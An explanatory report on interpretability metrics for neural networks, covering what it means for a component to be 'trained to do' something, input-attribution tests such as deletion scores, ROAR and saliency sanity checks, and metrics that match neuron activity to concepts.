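# Interpretability metrics for neural networks, and whether they show what each component was trained to do

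## Components, behaviours and four meanings of "trained to do"

An artificial neural network is a program whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose a training procedure that sets the weights, rather than setting them by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability is the effort to find out what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Interpretability metrics are numbers that measure how well an explanation fits the network, how important one part of the network is, or how easy that part is to understand.

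Developers would like to use interpretability metrics to learn what training shaped a given part of a network to do. They could then look for the parts behind a harmful behaviour, or remove one ability without affecting the rest. Whether they can learn this from any metric depends on what "part", "behaviour" and "trained to do" mean.

### The parts of a network

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes on a new list. The numbers it computes for a given input are its activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

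A neuron is a unit with one activation per input, *a* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*). Here *x* is the list of incoming numbers, *w* the neuron's incoming weights, *b* a constant, and σ a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Outgoing weights carry *a* to later layers. The incoming weights determine when the neuron is active, and the outgoing weights determine what its activity does to the rest of the network. The inputs that activate a neuron don't always indicate its effect, and several metrics measure only one of the two.

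Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer adds to that list twice. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and then its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which holds the neurons, transforms each token's list separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

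*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Because the contributions add up, researchers can remove or replace one and see how the output changes. The output is a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

A direction φ in a layer's activations is a fixed pattern across the whole list of activations *h*, and its strength on an input is the sum of the products φᵢ*h*ᵢ. A single neuron is the special case where φ has a one in one place and zeros elsewhere. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate its axes and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the computation.

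The choice of part greatly affects the size of the circuits researchers find, where a circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found circuits about a hundred times smaller when they counted neurons inside the MLP blocks than when they counted positions in the blocks' outputs. No choice is natural for every purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review, concludes that neurons, attention heads and layers all fail to divide a network cleanly. This report therefore uses "component" loosely for any of these parts, a direction or a whole circuit.

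### Fixing a behaviour

The claim "this component is responsible for grammar" is too vague to test. We need to define a behaviour by a set of inputs and a score before we can test whether a component is responsible for it.

Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Their inputs are unfinished sentences such as "The parents", each paired with a counterpart ("The parent") that calls for the other form of the verb. After "The parents", the score is logit("are") − logit("is"). Harder templates place other nouns between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four templates, they used 300 pairs to choose neurons and 40 others to test the choice. The model kept nearly all of its score when about 200 neurons operated normally and all the others were held at their average values.

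That result depends on the score as well as the neurons. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything that raises both equally, so a component that signals "a verb comes next" could be indispensable to the sentence and still score zero. Sharkey and colleagues give a similar case, in which a researcher copies activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". The comparison identifies components that matter for answering Rome rather than Paris, but it misses those that make the answer a city, because they do the same thing in both runs.

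The inputs tested also limit the claim. Success on four sentence templates does not establish that the same neurons handle agreement in questions, or in sentences where twenty words separate subject and verb. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the usual contrast between studying a network's insides and studying its behaviour is misleading, since researchers often infer an internal component's role by intervening on it and observing how the network behaves. A poorly chosen behaviour therefore leads to a poor description of the component.

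### One loss for the whole network

Training lowers a single number, the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. In the first and longest stage of training a language model, the loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, draws a random batch of training text, works out how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

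*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this a very large number of times.

For an incoming weight of one neuron, the chain rule splits the gradient in two: ∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*L*/∂*a* × ∂*a*/∂*w*. The factor ∂*L*/∂*a* is how much the loss would change if the neuron were slightly more active, which depends on everything later in the network. The factor ∂*a*/∂*w* depends on the neuron's input. Each weight gets its own gradient, but all the gradients come from the same *L*, which has no term specifying what a particular neuron should do. If a neuron ends up detecting legal text, that is because small changes in that direction happened to lower the loss, given what all the other neurons were doing at the time. Later stages of training, such as training on human ratings of answers, use a different objective but usually apply it to the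 network's output in the same way.

Strictly speaking, then, training gives a task only to the network as a whole. Different random starting weights might also have led to a different division of work among its parts. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which calls for more study of the training process, observes that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they typically do not know whether it exists in a copy trained from different starting weights, or even in the same model partway through training.

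### Polysemantic units and superposition

Nothing in the loss rewards a unit for responding to only one thing, so a unit can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer of dimension *n* linearly representing many more than *n* features. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations.

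This is possible, for example, in a layer with two neurons and three features whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the feature's direction. If one feature is present at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, so a later neuron that discards negative values recovers it exactly. If two are present at that strength, each has a reading of 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel and the information is lost, so the scheme works only when features rarely occur together. Its drawback is that the first neuron's activation varies with all three features and the second neuron's with two.

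Small artificial networks learn arrangements like this one, but it is less certain that superposition accounts for the polysemantic units in large language models. Barez and colleagues still call this explanation a hypothesis, and cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for every feature. Rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes also produces polysemantic neurons, without any crowding. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

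Some of the apparent mixing of concepts may have an even simpler explanation. A neuron active on both the lender and the riverside kind of "bank" may just be responding to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) separated the effect of a shared word from that of a shared meaning. In models with 110 million to 70 billion weights, overlap was consistently higher for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Between 18% and 36% of the features in sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as combinations of learned features, also blended senses.

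Neurons can still be useful to study. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits as small and as faithful as circuits of autoencoder features. But they tested each behaviour separately, so a neuron in one of those circuits could also contribute to other behaviours.

### Four questions in one

"What was this part trained to do?" can mean any of the following:

1. What does it respond to?
2. What does it contribute to?
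3. Which training data shaped it?
4. What would change if someone edited it?

Consider a hypothetical but plausible neuron in a language model that is active on legal text. A researcher runs a million passages through the model and finds that the hundred with the highest activations all come from contracts and court judgments. This result establishes what the neuron responds to, at least for those passages.

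Next the researcher switches the neuron off. The model predicts legal vocabulary as well as before, because other neurons carry the same information. It gets worse only at predicting the capital letters that contracts put on defined terms such as "the Tenant". So the neuron responds to legal text in general and contributes to the capitalisation of these terms.

The training records also show that most of the steps that built the neuron came from software licences, which programmers paste at the top of thousands of code files. The neuron would have turned out much the same if the developer had left every court judgment out of the training data.

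Finally, the developer doubles the neuron's outgoing weights, hoping to make capitals in contracts more reliable. But the neuron is also weakly active on formal letters, and the edited model now writes polite emails in the style of a lease. Switching the neuron off had not revealed this because its activity on letters was too weak for the change to be visible. That test measures what the neuron does in the network as trained, not in the network produced by the edit.

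Similar gaps appear in real networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) reviews work on image-recognition networks in which selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds to one kind of input over others, was a poor predictor of the unit's importance to the task. The same review cites interventions by Bau and others that did find functional roles for some interpretable units, so what a unit responds to is sometimes a fair guide to what it contributes. A unit's training history can also be misleading. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* reports a 2023 result that selective units were a remnant of early training and of little use for explaining how well-performing networks work. Barez and colleagues warn that even when researchers have confirmed a mechanism by intervention, editing it may not give them reliable control over the behaviour.

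### Two senses of function

Philosophers of biology have argued for decades over what it means to say that the function of the heart is to pump blood, and two of their answers apply here. Robert Cummins (1975) defined a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen. This causal-role account doesn't depend on the part's history. Larry Wright (1973) defined function by origin. In his analysis, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Later accounts in this tradition, including Ruth Millikan's, are based on the history of selection or reproduction, so a thing's function is the effect for which its predecessors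 were selected.

The accounts disagree about failure. For Cummins, a heart too damaged to circulate enough blood lacks that function, while on the selected-effect view it has the function but fails to perform it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) attributes the same idea about words to Millikan, that their functions depend on their reproductive history and not on what they do on one occasion.

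A component's causal role is what it contributes to. "What was it trained to do" sounds more like a question about selected effects, and some writers take it that way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws an analogy with selected effects, treating the function of a configuration of weights as its role in minimising the loss during training. Gradient descent differs from natural selection because it computes which way to change the weights instead of relying on random variation. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers this objection but still counts gradient descent as cumulative selection, arguing that allowing a biased search to count does little harm.

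A harder problem for the analogy is that training adds up many small changes. With a constant step size η, a weight's final value is its starting value minus η times the sum of its gradients over every training batch. Thousands of different effects on thousands of different texts may each have contributed a little to that sum, so there may be no single effect for which training "selected" the component. A selected-effect answer also requires knowing both which data shaped the component and what it did with those data that lowered the loss. In the invented case, the data are the licences, and the useful effect might have been predicting capital letters or predicting the next standard clause.

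### Methods, metrics and the order of the evidence

A method produces a candidate explanation, such as a list of neurons, a set of highlighted words, or a sentence like "active on legal text", and a metric grades it. Sharkey and colleagues treat describing a component and validating the description as separate steps, and complain that researchers have too often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

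Some metrics score a neuron, and others score a written explanation of it. If the legal neuron's average activation is 0.9 on legal passages and 0.1 on everything else, a selectivity score compares those two averages to score the neuron. To score the explanation "active on legal text", researchers can have a person or another model use it to predict the neuron's activations on new passages, then compare the predictions with the real values. A very selective neuron can have a bad explanation, such as "active on Latin words", and a neuron with an excellent explanation may have no effect on any output. It is not always clear which of these a published score measures.

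Input attribution metrics come first because they concern the network's inputs and don't necessarily measure anything about its components. Next come metrics of activity, first for single units and then for probes and learned features, followed by metrics based on switching components off or swapping their activity. Two checks on all these metrics follow: whether a good score singles out one explanation, and how well the metrics work on networks whose mechanism researchers already know. The remaining evidence comes from editing, training history, and networks whose developers assigned behaviours to chosen components in advance.

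## Metrics for explanations of which inputs mattered

An input attribution explains one output of a network by giving each part of the input a number for how much it contributed. In a sentence the parts are usually words. In an image they are pixels or patches, and researchers often display the numbers as a heat map called a saliency map. The simplest method takes the gradient of the output score *S* with respect to each part, ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, which is how much *S* would change if *x*ᵢ changed slightly. Occlusion deletes one word at a time and records the change in the score. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input *x̄* that stands for missing information, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from *x̄* to the real input:

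attributionᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Developers therefore need a way to grade attributions, but they can't check them against the right answer because nobody knows which parts of the input the network used. Researchers have proposed many substitutes for that check. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found 362 publications on metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

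### Deleting and restoring words

A deletion test removes parts of the input in order, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest, and records the network's score after each removal. If the ranking is good, the score should fall early. Suppose a classifier gives "A great and moving film" a 0.95 probability of being a positive review, and an attribution ranks the words *great*, *moving*, *film*, *and*, *A*. With invented numbers, the test might go like this:

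| Words removed | Words left | Score | Drop from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A great and moving film | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | A and moving film | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | A and film | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | A and | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | A | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The deletion curve is the score plotted against the number of words removed. The average drop over the six rows is 1.95/6, or about 0.33. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call this average comprehensiveness. For an input *x* of *L* words and an attribution *e*, it is

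κ(*x*, *e*) = (1/(*L* + 1)) Σ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its top *l* words)], summed from *l* = 0 to *L*.

With a worse ranking, such as *film*, *A*, *and*, *great*, *moving*, the score would stay high for the first three removals, and comprehensiveness might be only 0.12.

An insertion test starts with nothing and restores the words in the same order. If "great" alone scores 0.85, "great moving" 0.93 and every longer version 0.95, the gaps from the full input's score are 0.45 with no words, then 0.10, 0.02 and zero. Their average, about 0.10, is the sufficiency score, and lower is better. DeYoung and others introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text in 2020. They also applied both metrics to a single chosen set of words, where comprehensiveness is the drop after deleting the set and sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. Sufficiency has a related meaning for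 components, where researchers ablate the rest of the network instead of the rest of the input.

The table shows one problem. A reviewer wouldn't write "A and film", so the classifier was probably never trained on anything like it. The low score might mean that the deleted words were important, or just that the network behaves erratically on broken sentences.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this problem was for images. Their classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information,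 and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The researcher computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the result and measures its accuracy. The larger the fall in accuracy, the better the attribution method scores. To check the procedure, they made an artificial dataset with 16 features, 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly and the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

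Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three image collections, training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) all did worse than picking pixels at random, and no better than an edge filter, which ignores the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random.

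Later work makes these rankings harder to trust. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of choosing pixels that use no information about the network. On a collection of bird photographs, retrained networks were 71% accurate after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% accurate after losing one random rectangle of the same area. ROAR evidently favours removing pixels in blocks. Song and colleagues also blurred existing saliency maps. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some of the differences were small. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of that success may be due to the shape of the removed regions. A poor ROAR score may likewise be due to shape,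 so it is weak evidence that a map is wrong.

ROAR also tests new networks rather than the one the attribution explains. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the score as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels carry information, which the new networks can use. For example, a bird-shaped hole could still reveal that the image showed a bird.

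### Maps that look right

Other metrics compare a saliency map with a region that a person has marked. The pointing game counts how often the map's highest value falls inside the marked object. Overlap metrics compare the area that the highlighted and marked regions share with the total area they cover. If the map highlights 100 pixels, the marked object covers 150 and they share 50, the overlap is 50/200, or 0.25.

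Both metrics assume that the network relies on the parts of an image that a person would. Zhou and Shah mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical markings near the lesion. A map that correctly highlighted the markings would score worse in the pointing game than an incorrect map centred on the lesion. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that people can't tell from a strange map whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault, and that how plausible an explanation looks may not match how faithful it is to the network.

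Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a saliency map can look plausible without depending on what the network learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a lot. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer, did change. Maps from guided backpropagation did not, even after every layer had been randomised, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

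With integrated gradients, an outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when the ranking included the values' signs, its correlation with the original map's ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a difference that a person looking at the maps could easily have missed.

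In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the networks had used its shape to choose their answer.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) revisited the tests and again found that methods that leave gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one determined the label. So a method that fails on one dataset may still be useful on another. Passing doesn't show that a method is useful either, because a method that turned the weights into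 random noise would also pass, since it would produce a different map for every network.

Stability metrics test whether a map stays the same when the input barely changes. A typical one is the largest value of ‖*e*(*x*′) − *e*(*x*)‖ / ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ over inputs *x*′ close to *x*. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies that show why stability matters, in which adversarial manipulation produced arbitrary maps with a negligible change in the prediction. But a map that is the same for every input is perfectly stable and gives no information about the network. And if a network switches from one clue to another between two similar inputs, a correct map should change too.

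### Searching for the best score

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the words and the network's outputs, so one can search directly for the order that scores best. Zhou and Shah used beam search to find an order that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Their program tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each by one word, and repeats until every word is ranked.

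On a sentiment classifier and film-review sentences averaging 19 words, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, was the best of five existing methods and scored 0.682 and 0.033. The search was also slightly faster. If these two scores measure the quality of an explanation, there is little reason to use any method other than the search.

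Zhou and Shah found little sign on four other scores that the search had exploited quirks of the metric. Removing words in the order the search ranked them flipped the classifier's decision after 25% of the words, compared with 28% for LIME, though the search did worse than LIME on the correlation between each word's rank and the effect of deleting it. Random rankings came first on one of the four scores, and Zhou and Shah concluded that this metric was flawed.

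They also ran a test with a known answer. They gave each review a random new label, so its original words no longer predicted the label, and then planted a word that did, such as "excellent" or "terrible". A network trained on these reviews can do well only by using the planted words. The score is the share of planted words that the attribution puts at the top of its ranking.

The search, LIME and occlusion all found every planted word. In a harder test, Zhou and Shah planted whole sentences in both classes, and the search found 67% of the words, LIME 72% and plain gradients 70%. Plain gradients did better than the search here, although they had the lowest comprehensiveness of the five existing methods on ordinary reviews. In another harder test, the clue was a choice between common words, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other. The search found 60% of these and random rankings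 found 27%. The search deletes words without replacing them, so it never tested the effect of changing "the" to "a".

Rankings chosen to score nearly as well as possible on deletion and insertion thus missed at least a third of the planted words. Some of these misses may not be errors, since a network could recognise "This is a great movie!" from "great" alone. Even so, the planted words tested something that deletion scores had not, because the researchers could check the rankings against a known answer that the attribution method had not been given.

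### When definitions of faithfulness disagree

Two metrics can rank explanations differently even when both are calculated correctly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) demonstrates this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third metric, infidelity. Infidelity treats an attribution as a prediction that a change *I* to the input will lower the score by the sum of *e*ᵢ*I*ᵢ, and measures the average squared error of that prediction.

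Their example is a model with four input features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time costs 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, which put different pairs of features at the top:

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
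| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution, (12, 3, 2, 1), exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature individually, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 on their own give a score of only 1, because the model responds to combinations of features. Features 2 and 3 give the highest score of any pair on their own, 7, and removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score the most, so each attribution is best on one metric.

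Shanklin and colleagues think the word "faithfulness" leaves open what an explanation should tell us, but they don't conclude that it is meaningless. In their view, a metric gives a definite answer once someone chooses which inputs to compare, what change in the score counts as a success and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can determine some of these choices. For instance, American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, so it makes sense to compare an applicant with someone who only just qualified.

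Even then, other choices remain. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value, a common method, splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2. A notice with room for two reasons would then list late payments and inquiries, although fixing either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either listed factor. Which reasons are more faithful depends on whether the notice should divide up responsibility or tell the applicant what to fix. The defence is a good one for a stated comparison, but a claim that an attribution is "faithful" can't be judged without further detail.

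### Why a perfect score leaves the component open

Once a developer has chosen a comparison, an attribution with a perfect score shows that the network classified the review as positive because of "great", but not which neurons or attention heads detected the word or used it to produce that classification.

Deletion, insertion and infidelity score an attribution using only the network's outputs on different inputs. For example, one network can compute 2·max(0, *x*) with a single neuron whose outgoing weight is 2, and another can compute it with two identical neurons whose outgoing weights are 1. Their outputs are the same for every *x*, so any attribution gets the same score on both. But switching off one neuron reduces the first network's output to zero and only halves the second's. Sarpong and Commey list a related property, implementation invariance, among the standard axioms for attribution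 methods, under which networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. This axiom is reasonable for explaining a prediction, but attributions that satisfy it can't show how a network divides the computation among its parts.

Gradients show where the information goes. If all the influence of an input *x* passes through a layer of neurons with activations *a*ⱼ, the chain rule gives

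∂*S*/∂*x* = Σⱼ ∂*S*/∂*a*ⱼ × ∂*a*ⱼ/∂*x*.

Each neuron contributes its own term, but the input attribution is only the sum of these terms. For positive *x*, that sum is 2 in both networks (2 × 1 in the first, 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 in the second). A researcher has to look at the neurons to recover the separate terms.

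## Metrics that match a unit's activity to a concept

The most direct way to study a neuron is to find out which inputs activate it. Researchers first did this by hand. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected individual neurons in text-processing networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Nobody can inspect millions of neurons by hand, and people can usually find something in common among the ten sentences that activate a neuron most, whether or not the neuron responds to it. Researchers have therefore developed metrics for how well a concept, such as "legal text", matches a unit's activity.

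### Two lists and a score

A researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, called the probing dataset, and records the unit's activation on each one. A person or another program then marks the inputs that contain the concept. This produces a list of activations, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, and a list of labels, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ. The metric is a formula for how well the two lists match. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that almost all published evaluations follow this pattern, although they look very different. Their framework, NeuronEval, covers 18 metrics and evaluations from 19 earlier studies.

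The labels can come from existing annotations, paid raters or another model, and each label can cover a whole input, one word or one pixel. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring an explanation on inputs that weren't used to produce it, because it may fit accidental patterns in the original inputs.

Several metrics need a yes-or-no answer about the unit, so the researcher chooses a cutoff and counts only, say, the top 5% of activations as active. If *A* is the set of inputs on which the unit is active, *C* is the set that contain the concept, and |*A*| is the number of inputs in *A*, then

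recall = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A*|

precision = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

intersection over union (IoU) = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A* ∪ *C*|.

Recall is the share of the unit's active inputs that contain the concept. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. These definitions use the concept to predict the unit's activity. Some papers instead treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names, so readers have to check the formula.

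Network Dissection (Bau and others, 2017) is an automatic method for naming the units of image networks. It uses a collection of images in which people have labelled the individual pixels with concepts such as "dog" and "grass". For each unit, the method compares the pixels where the unit is highly active with the pixels labelled with each concept, and finds the concept with the highest IoU, the overlap measure from the tests of saliency maps. It can only find concepts that are labelled in the images.

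Other metrics use the activations themselves. Mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest. The class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience, divides a similar difference by a sum:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

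Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one. For the legal neuron, whose averages are 0.9 and 0.1, both metrics equal 0.8. Multiplying all its activations by ten would raise the mean activation difference to 8 but leave the selectivity index unchanged.

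A unit can have a high index and still respond to several classes. With 1,000 classes, a unit that is equally active on ten of them and silent on the rest has μ_rest = 9/999 of its maximum and scores 0.98. The score is only 0.38 for a unit that is equally active on five of ten classes and silent on the other five.

Bills and others (2023) scored plain-language explanations of a neuron by having a language model use them to predict the neuron's activation on each word of a text. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose the real activations on four words are 0, 2, 8 and 2, and the model predicts 0, 5, 10 and 5. The correlation is 0.94 even though every prediction above zero is too high, because correlation ignores the scale of the numbers. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a system for explaining polysemantic neurons, uses the same kind of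 score on held-out text. A low score may result from a poor explanation or from poor predictions by the model using it.

### Labels that are too general or too specific

Oikarinen and colleagues show how these metrics can disagree with an invented neuron that responds to pets. The probing dataset has six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. They score four possible labels for it:

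| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score because all three active images show animals. Precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores because every dog and every cat activates the neuron. Of these three metrics, only IoU singles out "pet". Pearson correlation is also highest for "pet", at 1, compared with 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined for "animal" because that label applies to every image and so doesn't vary.

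Explanations of real units are sometimes too specific and sometimes too general. "Cats" is too specific for a polysemantic neuron that is active on both cats and cars, and "birds" is too general for a neuron that is active only on flying birds. A common way to check explanations is to show human raters the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the explanation describes them. This method can't detect an explanation that is too general, because the raters never see an image on which the unit was inactive. Their answers measure only recall, so "animal" would score as well as "pet" for a unit that is active only on pets.

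Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two mistakes into tests of the metrics. Both start from the correct label for a unit, or the best available one. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until it covers about twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too general. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. They counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for units in image and language networks:

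| Metric | Units whose score fell with missing labels | Units whose score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

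Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the label and the unit agree. AUC is the probability that a random active input has a higher concept score than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff for the concept score changes. F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting each list's average first, so adding a constant to a unit's activations can change it.

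To pass, a metric had to detect the damaged labels more than 90% of the time, both on real units and on simulated units that matched a concept exactly. Only the last five metrics in the table clearly passed. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, the results were essentially the same.

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a unit exactly matches a concept that occurs in one of every 1,000 inputs. Removing the label from half of the inputs with the concept lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, because the unit still matches the label on every input without the concept. Mean activation difference falls by about the same amount, because the few active inputs that lost their label hardly change the average over all unlabelled inputs. Many neurons and autoencoder features are active this rarely.

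The choice of inputs can make even correlation fail. To save computation, Bills and others calculated it on a sample in which half of the texts were those that activated the neuron most and half were random. If a neuron is active on one passage in 1,000, and an overly general label also covers another one in 1,000, a random draw of 25 passages has only about a 2.5% chance of including any that the label wrongly covers, so the wrong label would nearly always get the same score as the right one. In the tests, correlation on samples like this detected extra labels for only 60% of units. Huang and others had already found in 2023 that explanations with very high scores on such samples could have fairly low F1 scores.

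Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on units with known concepts, mostly from the final layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a label and measured how well each metric ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. Guessing would score about 0, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Pearson correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67, while correlation on the samples that take less work reached only 0.66. These results may not hold for units in hidden layers, and passing the two label tests is only a minimum requirement. Still, correlation over ordinary inputs is the best supported of these metrics for judging what a unit responds to.

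The result of such a metric applies only to the dataset used to probe the unit. In 2021 Bolukbasi and others found neurons in the language model BERT that appeared to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measures part of this uncertainty by resampling the probing data, and produces a set of candidate concepts with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. But resampling a dataset can't show how a unit responds to a kind of text the dataset doesn't contain.

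### Whether people can predict a unit's response

Some units respond to visual patterns that are hard to put into words. Borowski and others devised a label-free test for image networks. Participants see images that strongly activate a unit and images that activate it least, then choose which of two new images activates it more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would be right half the time.

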